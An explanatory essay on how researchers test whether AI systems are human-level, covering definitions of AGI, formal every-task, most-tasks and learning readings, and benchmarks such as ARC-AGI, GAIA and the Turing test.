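# How to test whether an AI system is human-level

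## What "human-level" means and what a test can show

A test for human-level artificial intelligence is a way to decide whether an AI system matches people at intellectual tasks. Proposals range from typed conversation with a judge (the Turing test) to puzzles, psychological test batteries and trials at paid work. Researchers disagree about the tests largely because they disagree about what "human-level" means: which people set the standard, which tasks count, and how many of those tasks a system has to get right. Many call the same goal "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, meaning an AI system with the breadth of human intelligence.

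The disagreement became concrete on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Eisenstadt and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their certificate covers only the theorem, and the evidence for Claude's share of the work is Alpöge's own account. *Claude-Assisted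 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that he steered the project toward a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

Other results from the same year concern much simpler tasks. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, gave six models 85 questions about images, such as which labelled points a tangled rope passes, or how many scraps of cloth match a given outline. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which topped most rankings for reasoning and coding, got 3.5%. *KidVis* (2026), which compared 20 models with six- and seven-year-olds, and *BabyVision* (2026) had found a similar human lead over older models in January. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026), citing Stanford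 University's annual AI Index, reports that a leading model solves postgraduate physics questions but reads an analogue clock correctly only about half the time.

This comparison needs care because the systems are different. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and the models that did badly on the rope were public ones from the summer or earlier. Results for GPT-6 Astra allow a closer comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In November, *ManipScope* (2026), a test of object handling with a robot, reported that the same model succeeded in 185 of 240 attempts, and in none of five attempts at lifting a pot onto a pad.

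People disagree about what counts as a human-level system. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that people may one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that machines still cannot drive as a 17-year-old can after 20 hours of practice. The three men were applying different standards, which predate this debate, rather than disputing a test score.

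### Where the terms came from

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), traces the first use of "AGI" to Mark Gubrud in 1997. He used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could serve in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg came up with the term independently in 2001, for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book, published in 2007, put more emphasis than Gubrud's definition on an AGI's ability to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

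In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2011) trace the ambition to build human-level AI to the field's founders in the 1950s, most of whose successors settled for "narrow AI". Their example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion but could not apply that skill to any other domain unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Their paper drew on two workshops held in 2008 and 2009 under the title "Evaluation and Metrics for Human Level AI". They took their working goal from Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". The first requirement on their own list is that a new task must not require anyone to reprogram the system.

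Later usage has loosened further. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google defends that view by separating generality from level of ability. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate. In this usage, a system can be an AGI without being human-level. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", which is close to saying that the term names no single threshold.

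### Three readings

Gubrud's "essentially any operation", Nilsson's "most of the tasks" and the 2007 book's emphasis on unforeseen problems are different requirements, and a system can meet one while failing another. To distinguish them, let T be the set of tasks in scope. For each task t in T, let s(t) be the system's performance and h(t) the human standard, on the same scale.

On the **every-task reading**, a system is human-level if s(t) ≥ h(t) for all t in T. This reading needs no arbitrary cut-off and no decision about which tasks matter more, but it is very strict. If h(t) is the score of a typical adult, hardly any adult reaches it on every task.

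On the **most-tasks reading**, the inequality must hold for at least a stated share q of the tasks in T. Nilsson's line is a version of this, with T restricted to paid work and q left at "most". OpenAI's charter takes the same form, defining AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, 2026).

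On the **learning reading**, the amount of practice a system needs to reach a score matters more than its current scores. Let n_h(t) be the practice a person needs to reach h(t), and n_s(t) the practice the system needs. The system is human-level if n_s(t) ≤ n_h(t) on tasks that are new to it. Strictly, we should also state whether this must hold for all such tasks or for most of them.

Suppose T contains ten tasks, and the human standard on each is 80 correct answers out of 100. A system scores 95 on nine of them and 50 on the tenth, which is reading an analogue clock.

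| Reading | Condition | Verdict on the ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Every-task | s(t) ≥ h(t) for all t | Not human-level, since 50 < 80 on the clock |
| Most-tasks | s(t) ≥ h(t) for a share q of tasks | Human-level if q is 0.9 or lower, otherwise not |
| Learning | n_s(t) ≤ n_h(t) on new tasks | Open until someone counts the practice |

The share in the middle row depends on how the tasks are divided. If we split clock reading into five tasks, one for each style of dial, a system that fails all five passes nine of fourteen tasks (64%) instead of nine of ten (90%), even though the system hasn't changed. A share means little until somebody has fixed how to divide and weight the tasks, and people who quote shares seldom fix either.

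In the learning row, the result depends on how much practice the system needs. Suppose a person who has never seen a dial scores 80 after 40 practice dials. If the system reaches 80 after 30, it failed earlier because it lacked exposure to dials, which this reading does not count against it. If it needs 40,000, it fails the clock task. The nine good scores do not show by themselves that the system learns as efficiently as a person, because it may have had more practice than any person could fit into a lifetime.

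LeCun's remark about driving fits this reading, because he compared the teenager's 20 hours with billions of hours of training data. One reader replied, in the thread that NDTV quotes, that the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". This objection has some force, because n_h(t) is 20 hours only if we leave out everything the teenager learned earlier about roads, objects and other people, and there is no agreed rule for how much prior experience to count on either side.

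### How researchers measure the two sides

In practice, s(t) comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (2026) describes an early one for language models, a set of grade-school maths problems that OpenAI's researchers used about five years ago. The human standard h(t) comes from a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on those problems, and the model at the time scored 55%. The researchers also thought that a bright middle-school student should solve every problem. A model that scored 70% would therefore have been above or well below human level, depending on whether the standard was the children's score or what the researchers expected of a bright middle-school student.

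Burnell and colleagues propose comparing the system with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and are given the same instructions and tools. Few published baselines come close to this. The baseline for the rope-tracing test, for example, had three participants.

By 2023, OpenAI's best model could easily solve the grade-school problems. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better or how much room for improvement remains. The scores still show that the systems can do those tasks.

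A high score can also mislead if the test items, or close copies of them, were in the system's training data, a problem called contamination. If the grade-school problems and their answers had appeared on web pages used to train a model, a good result might reflect recall more than skill at arithmetic. To address this, Burnell and colleagues recommend a private test set audited by an independent third party.

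A score also depends on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, notes and tools during a test. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that discarded its reasoning after each move, and 99.9% with one that kept it. So s(t) belongs to a model together with its harness, and a score reported for the model alone is incomplete. Burnell and colleagues accept this and would test the whole system, though they concede that the result is awkward, and compare it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

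When researchers collect such scores over many tasks, current systems usually show a jagged profile, doing very well on some tasks and poorly on others that people find no harder. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes this as a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measured case. It tested models on tasks that 1,547 children aged five to twelve had taken in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Two commercial models, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every maths item in the analysis correctly. But on mental rotation, where the child picks which of two shapes is a turned copy of a third, every model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Strengths also differed within the maths task, where children were better at addition and worse at fractions, relative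 to the models.

Those models date from early 2026 or before, but newer ones still have uneven abilities. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted, though this is one reviewer's impression rather than a measurement. People's abilities are uneven too, as Adams and colleagues point out, but machines differ from people in where their weaknesses are. An adult who can do postgraduate physics can almost certainly read a clock, and examiners have always relied on that sort of inference without having to defend it.

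### What one failure settles, and what a list of passes settles

The every-task reading is a universal claim, so a single counterexample disproves it. If there is one task t* in T with s(t*) < h(t*), the system is not human-level on that reading, however well it does on other tasks. Passes can prove the claim only if T is a finite list and someone has tested the system on all of it, because the claim also covers tasks nobody has tried. Burnell and colleagues face this limit in their own scheme. They say that even a system at the 99th percentile of their human sample on every ability they measure would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

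One wrong answer is not enough for a counterexample, though, because s(t) is a rate of success and a single failure does not establish a rate. The three people who traced ropes and counted scraps of cloth also made mistakes, between 2% and 6% of the time. In *ManipScope*, GPT-6 Astra moved a can onto a coaster in three of five attempts, which shows that it has the capability to do the task but lacks the reliability to do it every time. Its failure in all five attempts with the pot is stronger evidence of a counterexample, because a system that succeeded half the time would fail every attempt in only one of 32 sets of five, on average.

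One can refute the every-task reading without naming a task on which the system falls short. Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He called the results extraordinarily impressive but concluded that language models are not better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, their speed would have led to far more results. Here T is mathematics alone and h(t) is the best human at each part of it, which is about as high a standard as anyone sets.

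On the most-tasks reading, a single failure does not refute the claim that a system is human-level. With 100 equally weighted tasks and q at 0.9, a critic needs eleven failures. The claim is also easier to defend than on the every-task reading, because results from a random sample of tasks can now help support it. If the true share of passes were below 0.9, a system's chance of passing k randomly chosen tasks in a row would be below 0.9 to the power k, which drops under 5% at k = 29. For a share of 0.99, the defender needs 299 straight passes. Small samples that include a failure support much less. Nine passes out of ten, for example, are compatible at the same 5% level with a true share as low as about 61%.

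This arithmetic assumes that the tasks were drawn at random from an agreed T, but benchmark designers choose tasks for particular purposes. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks so that a single description of the image would not be enough to answer. FrontierMath's designers wanted problems at the edge of research. Neither the 10.6% on Zhang and colleagues' tasks nor the 98% on FrontierMath therefore estimates a share of human tasks.

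If "human-level" means learning new tasks as quickly as a person, whether a test can prove or refute the claim depends on whether it covers every task or only some. If it covers every task, one well-documented case of slower learning is enough to refute it, but quick learning on any number of tasks doesn't prove it, because the system may learn the next one more slowly.

A test can be used for exclusion or certification. Failing an exclusion test is meant to show that a system is not human-level, but passing it proves little. Certification is a finding, based on stated evidence, that a system is human-level. On the every-task reading, exclusion is easy because one failed task is enough. On the most-tasks reading, failing an easy task matters only as a sign that the system would fail other tasks too. Zhang and colleagues treat failures on their test as such a sign. They trace the errors to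 a missing ability to go back to an image and look again, and they argue that wiring inspection, microscopy and reading floor plans draw on the same ability.

Passes also need a link of that sort. In this notation, the Riemann proof is a single task on which s(t) is higher than anyone had achieved. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in those domains and still struggle to plan a wedding.

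## The case that failing easy tasks rules a system out

Most AI benchmarks have become harder for people as AI systems have improved, but the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests these systems, sets puzzles that ordinary people can do without training. It reasons that a system that fails such puzzles is not human-level, whatever else it can do. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, made this argument in a Scientific American interview, *AI’s Achilles Heel*, in the summer of 2025. As long as anyone can "still find problems that humans can do but AI cannot", he said, "then we do not have AGI". He also said that AGI will have arrived once people "can no longer come up with" such problems.

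The second statement does not follow from the first, though Kamradt treats them as sides of one definition. The first applies the every-task reading to whatever ordinary people can do, so one well-established failure is enough to rule a system out. The second relies on a search that finds no more failures, which may happen because none are left or because the people searching kept to one kind of puzzle. When it announced its second benchmark, ARC Prize (2025) defined AGI as the point at which the gap between what is easy for humans and what is hard for AI reaches zero. It explained zero as having no tasks left that "we can find", which makes the answer depend on who is looking and for how long.

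The exclusion rule is by far the stronger of the two. If a system fails a puzzle that ordinary people solve in a few minutes, its defenders can't complain that the standard was too high. Failing a research problem doesn't show that a system is below human level, because nearly everyone would fail it too. Kamradt grants that models pass graduate exams and do many things better than he does. He calls this "spiky intelligence" and says the models lack the human ability to generalise, meaning to do things outside one's training. People learn to speak English, ride a bicycle and drive a car starting with little beyond what evolution gave them. The foundation's founders, Mike Knoop and François Chollet, made the same point in January 2025, saying that many things were still quick for humans and slow for AI (ARC Prize, 2025).

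Someone who takes "human-level" to mean matching humans on most tasks can accept that a system fails a few puzzles and still call it human-level. A failure should change that person's mind only if it is evidence of how the system learns. To argue that it is, the foundation relies on a theory that Chollet published before the foundation existed.

### Skill and the speed of learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, rather than skill at a particular task. People have to learn chess, so when a person plays well we can infer that they are good at learning and could have learned many other things. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its developers may have supplied the knowledge themselves or given it unlimited practice. Chollet argues that with enough of either, developers can give a program any level of skill.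 Performance on a single task therefore doesn't demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

Chollet turned this into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a set of tasks T is

I = average over t in T of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving task t, and ω is a weight for how much we value solving it. C is a curriculum, a possible course of training that brings the system up to θ, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula, so a learner that reaches θ only some of the time receives a lower score.

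The other three terms measure information. Sol is the shortest program that performs the task at level θ, and H(Sol) is its length in bits.

- **Priors (P)** are the share of Sol that the system already contains before training, or [H(Sol) − H(Sol | start)] / H(Sol), where H(Sol | start) is the length of the shortest program that produces Sol given the untrained system.
- **Experience (E)** is the relevant new information that each step of training offers, added up and divided by H(Sol). Repeating a lesson adds nothing once the learner has absorbed it.
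- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the share of Sol still missing if one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that did perfectly in training. If the simplest thing that worked in training also works in the test, GD is zero and the task contributes nothing to the score.

Suppose Sol is 100 bits long, and two learners both reach θ after training that gives each of them 30 relevant bits (E = 0.3). The first started with 20 bits of the solution (P = 0.2) and had to work out the remaining 50 (GD = 0.5). The second started with 60 bits (P = 0.6) and had to work out only 10 (GD = 0.1). The fraction is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first learner and 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, for the second. By this formula, the first learner is about nine times as intelligent on the task, even though both perform it equally well.

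Nobody can apply the formula exactly to a real system. No program can calculate H in general, and Chollet calls it impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full. He therefore designed a test that tries to keep P and E the same for everyone. Every task is new, which rules out practice, and comes with only a few examples. The tasks draw only on core knowledge, the small stock of assumptions that people are born with or acquire very early, according to a theory from developmental psychology. Chollet lists four kinds: the assumption that objects hold together and persist, the assumption that some things pursue goals, a sense of small numbers, and basic geometry. A puzzle may not use words, arrows or pictures of things like cats. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a puzzle in English would handicap people who don't know English, as well as any AI without extensive training on text.

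Language models fit this scheme badly. Chollet wrote in 2019 that such a test should not be used on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, and a model trained on a large part of the web very likely has them. A failure is easier to interpret than a pass, because a model that passes may have learned much of the answer in training, while one that fails does so despite that advantage. The exception is a model that lacks a prior people start with. If a model reads a grid as rows of digits and does not recognize a patch of equal digits as one object, its failure reflects that missing prior and is weak evidence about how fast it learns.

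Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sympathetic discussion in dialogue form, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. That is almost enough for the exclusion argument, because if people learn new things efficiently and a system does not, the system lacks part of what makes people intelligent, even if intelligence has other parts.

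### Rules from a few coloured grids

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, contains 1,000 tasks. Each has a few pairs of input and output grids, 3.3 on average, with cells in up to ten colours. Within a task, the same hidden rule turns each input into its output. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw its output from scratch, including choosing the grid's size.

In one of Chollet's examples, the input shows a red object and a blue object apart, and in the output the red one has moved until it touches the blue one. With no written explanation, the solver has to see a patch of red cells as a single object, notice that the blue object stays where it is, and work out what stops the movement. A rule such as "move red four cells to the right" might fit one pair and fail on the next, while "move red towards blue until they touch" fits them all. The solver then applies that rule to a grid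 where the two objects are in new positions, and every cell of the answer must be correct. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test grid, which the foundation later cut to two, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report on the test's third version, reports that the winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Larger language models brought little improvement, and as late as March 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 10.3%. Scores rose when systems began to adapt while working on a task. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5% by continuing to train its model during the test, and o3-preview, an OpenAI system that reasons at length before it answers, reached 75.7% on a low-compute setting.

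The foundation takes this history as evidence that ARC-AGI-1 measured something other benchmarks missed. For years, more training data had raised scores on nearly every other benchmark but not on this one. The inference is reasonable, but the foundation runs the test, and the test had faults. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that most tasks took only one or two steps of reasoning, that certain kinds of rule recurred, and that a system with enough computing power could solve many tasks by search.

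ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was meant to close these gaps. It kept the grids and the restriction to core knowledge but dropped every kind of task that brute force had solved in 2020. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced it, describes new tasks written around weaknesses the designers had seen in reasoning models. Some tasks have several rules that interact, some have a rule that changes with context, and some use shapes as symbols. An average task takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first version. In a controlled study, each evaluation task was solved within two attempts by at least two people. The average participant scored 60%, however, so "easy for humans" means that some untrained people can do each task, though a typical person would fail many of them.

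At launch, language models that answered without extended reasoning scored 0%, and o3-preview scored an estimated 4%. ARC Prize also began to report cost, because it regards an expensive search through possible answers as a poor sign of intelligence. It put the cost per task at $200 for o3-preview and $17 for its human panel. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest and that the best scored 24%. The most successful approaches wrote a program for each task and improved it in a loop. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%.

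By then, the foundation had stopped taking high scores on the grids at face value. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses that colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It also describes how a developer could go further by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both versions of the grid test, by accident or on purpose. The colour code shows that the model had been exposed to ARC material, but not how much of its score depended on that exposure.

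### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with short video games. Each game shows a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing on the screen explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to learn this by trying things, then use it on later levels, which combine several mechanics. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

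The designers tried to prevent systems from succeeding through luck or preparation. They rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether a single program less than half as long as two separate programs could solve both. They also kept 110 of the 135 games private and made these harder than the public ones, with different mechanics. At least two of the ten people who tried each game had to complete it on first sight.

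Scoring follows Chollet's idea that efficiency matters more than eventual success. For each level, let a be the number of actions the AI takes and h the human baseline, roughly the number a middling successful tester needed. The score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 scores 1, one that takes 20 scores 0.25, and one that takes 100 scores 0.01. The cap of 1.15 limits how much one lucky shortcut can raise the average. The report's text gives the ceiling as 115%, but the printed formula caps the ratio before squaring it, so a level can count for up to 1.32. Only moves in the game count as actions, and there is no limit on how long the model can reason between them.

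Later levels weigh more. In a game with n levels, level l has weight l, and if the AI completes the first k levels its score for the game is

G = min( Σ(l ≤ k) l / Σ(l ≤ n) l , Σ(l ≤ k) l · S(l) / Σ(l ≤ n) l )

The first term limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed. With five levels, the weights add up to 15, so an AI that completes three levels at the human pace gets 6/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as the baseline on those levels, it gets 10%. The benchmark score is the average of G over all games.

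Under these rules, an AI that finished every level of every game would still score only 4% if it took five times as many actions as the baseline. An AI that completed just the introductory level of each five-level game at the human pace would score 6.7%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it was not completing even the introductory levels efficiently. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) had first given 0.26% for frontier AI and 100% for humans. The two newer models in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* scored lower than Opus 4.6, at 0.43% and 0.18%.

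For several months these scores were the best-known evidence that frontier models were not human-level, but there were already signs that part of the difficulty was visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games to text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the private games used for the official ranking, cleared every level of all five. The text games may have been easier for other reasons, since the public games are easier than the private ones and the conversion could not preserve all the spatial logic.

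OpenAI reported another cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness, the software that ran the model on the games, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

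### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Five weeks later, on 3 September, Kamradt published the results for GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with what ARC Prize calls the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

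With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when reasoning effort was set to none. What the model could remember therefore affected its score much more than how long it reasoned before each move. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%. That is still a very large gain in two months, whichever harness is fairer.

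Astra also learned these games at least as fast as people do, by ARC Prize's own measure. The foundation reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the state of play and plan ahead.

It was much less cost-efficient than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if each of the 55 semi-private games was played once. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize had used cost to compare people with AI on the second version, but the third version's action score leaves cost out. Chollet's formula does too, because it counts information and treats computing power as a separate kind of efficiency that could be added.

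ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" but declined to call Astra an AGI. It said it had warned at launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its reasons were that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. Kamradt had similarly said of the first version in 2025 that it measures learning within a limited domain and so does not measure AGI.

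This caution is right, but it is hard to reconcile with the second half of Kamradt's definition. If running out of puzzles that people can do and AI cannot were enough for AGI, a foundation whose job is to find such puzzles should have been at least close to announcing it. The foundation could reply that the definition covers all possible tasks and its benchmarks sample only a few, but then no benchmark result could ever show that AGI had arrived. In practice, the foundation now uses its tests to rule systems out, which is all that the first half of the definition supports.

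The scores have since risen slightly further. The table's figures up to March 2026 come from ARC Prize's announcements and technical reports. Most of the later ones come from its *Results*, which lists one score per model and benchmark without naming the harness. The entries for 2020, 2024 and November 2025 are contest winners, which worked under limits on computing power.

| Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
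|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 20% | – | – |
| 2024 | 53.5% | – | – |
| March 2025 | 75.7% (o3-preview, low) | about 4% (o3-preview, low) | – |
| November 2025 | – | 24% | – |
| March 2026 | – | – | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| June 2026 | 98.5% (Claude Fable 5) | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5) | – |
| July 2026 | 97.5% (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6) | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5) |
| September 2026 | 98.5% (GPT-6) | 95.0% (GPT-6) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra; 62.7% with the Standard harness) |
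| November 2026 | 98.5% (GPT-6.2) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 100.00% (GPT-6.2) |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% on the games in November, so the leading models of three companies have saturated them. Other models have scored far lower. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first version, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the second version and 7.78% on the third. These gaps are good evidence that passing one set of easy tasks doesn't mean a system can pass the next, although the harness may account for part of the gaps.

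They also support the foundation's habit of building a new test whenever AI systems beat an old one. Alongside the Astra results, ARC Prize said it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, but it did not name a successor. Neither sounds like something most adults can do without training. If the next benchmark measures these abilities instead, it will no longer test for the kind of failure that Kamradt's argument depends on.

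### Everyday questions

ARC's designers avoid anything that a person might have learned at school or work. GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, applies the exclusion rule to tasks that depend on such learning. Its 466 questions (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023, *GAIA*) are conceptually simple for people but take several steps, such as searching the web, reading a file or using a tool. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reproduces one that asks how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to reach the Moon if he could keep up his record marathon pace. Answering it requires looking up his pace, finding the Moon's smallest distance from Earth on Wikipedia, dividing, and rounding to the nearest thousand. A mistake in any of these simple steps can make the answer wrong.

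When GAIA came out, people answered 92% of its questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. Models were then starting to beat people at professional tasks in law and chemistry, and Mialon and colleagues thought benchmark designers were wrong to respond with ever harder questions. They proposed that, to count as AGI, a system must be as robust as the average person on questions like theirs, which is a necessary condition only. Chollet's objection to skill tests applies to GAIA, because developers can train a system to do well at web research without making it better at learning something new. Failure still counts against a system on the every-task reading, since an assistant that cannot look up two numbers and divide them falls short of most office workers.

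The human lead has shrunk since then. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 language models on the 165 public validation questions, and the best, Claude Opus 4, got 64.8%. If the public questions are as hard as the full set, that cuts the gap from 77 percentage points to about 27. The top models in that comparison date from August 2025 or earlier, so the result does not show whether people are still ahead. The answers to the public questions have been available since 2023, so the models may have seen them. Because these agents search the live web, the same agent can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. A test of robustness would need to count how often each agent succeeds over many runs.

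### Driving and household robots

Yann LeCun, a co-author of GAIA, used the same form of argument for physical tasks in a reply to Elon Musk on 22 November 2026. NDTV reports that he wrote that there is still no level-5 self-driving car, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He compared a teenager's 20 hours of practice with the developers' billions of hours of data. He also wrote that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do "with no prior training", and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". LeCun was disputing Musk's claim of superintelligence, but if his argument works, it also rules out human-level AI on the every-task and learning readings.

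The reply that the teenager "had 17 years of training" is a point about priors in Chollet's sense. A learner driver already knows that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it. The eight-year-old has spent eight years handling objects, even if nobody has taught her a particular chore. Counting all this experience does not remove the difference LeCun describes, because seventeen years contain about 149,000 hours, including sleep, and one billion hours is more than 6,000 times as many. A better objection is that hours are the wrong unit. Chollet's measure counts only relevant information that is new to the learner, and most hours on a motorway provide very little of it. The teenager also starts with whatever evolution has built into human vision and movement, which nobody knows how to convert into hours.

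Another commenter disputed the failure itself, saying that self-driving cars already carry paying customers and drive better than people. If that is true, the remaining gap is that the cars drive well only on routes a company has chosen, not wherever a person can drive. That gap is enough to support LeCun's claim about level 5, but it is much smaller than his comparison with a novice suggests. A third commenter said LeCun sounded like people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". This is a fair warning against treating a present failure as permanent, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 99.9% in less than six months. But Kamradt's rule is about whether people can find such failures now, so a later system's success would not make the current one human-level.

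The failures LeCun describes may also not be failures of intelligence. A person who loses the use of her hands can no longer load a dishwasher, but nobody concludes that her intelligence has fallen below the human level. A robot may fail at the same job because of clumsy grippers or poor sensors. Its failure would count against human-level intelligence only if someone showed that the fault lay in how it perceives the scene, plans its movements or learns from its mistakes.

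## The case for testing by conversation

In a typed conversation, a machine's clumsy grippers don't count against it, because the judge never meets the machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) based his test on a guessing game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part. He wanted this question to replace "Can machines think?", because he thought answering that by the ordinary meaning of the words would require an opinion poll.

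Someone who sets puzzles or work samples has to decide beforehand which abilities matter. Turing's interrogator can decide during the conversation, because typed questions can cover almost any field of human endeavour and each question can build on the last answer. If a player sounds vague about chess, the interrogator can describe a position and ask for a move. This makes the test attractive as a way to certify that a machine is human-level, because the questions can't be predicted and the machine has to be able to handle any topic.

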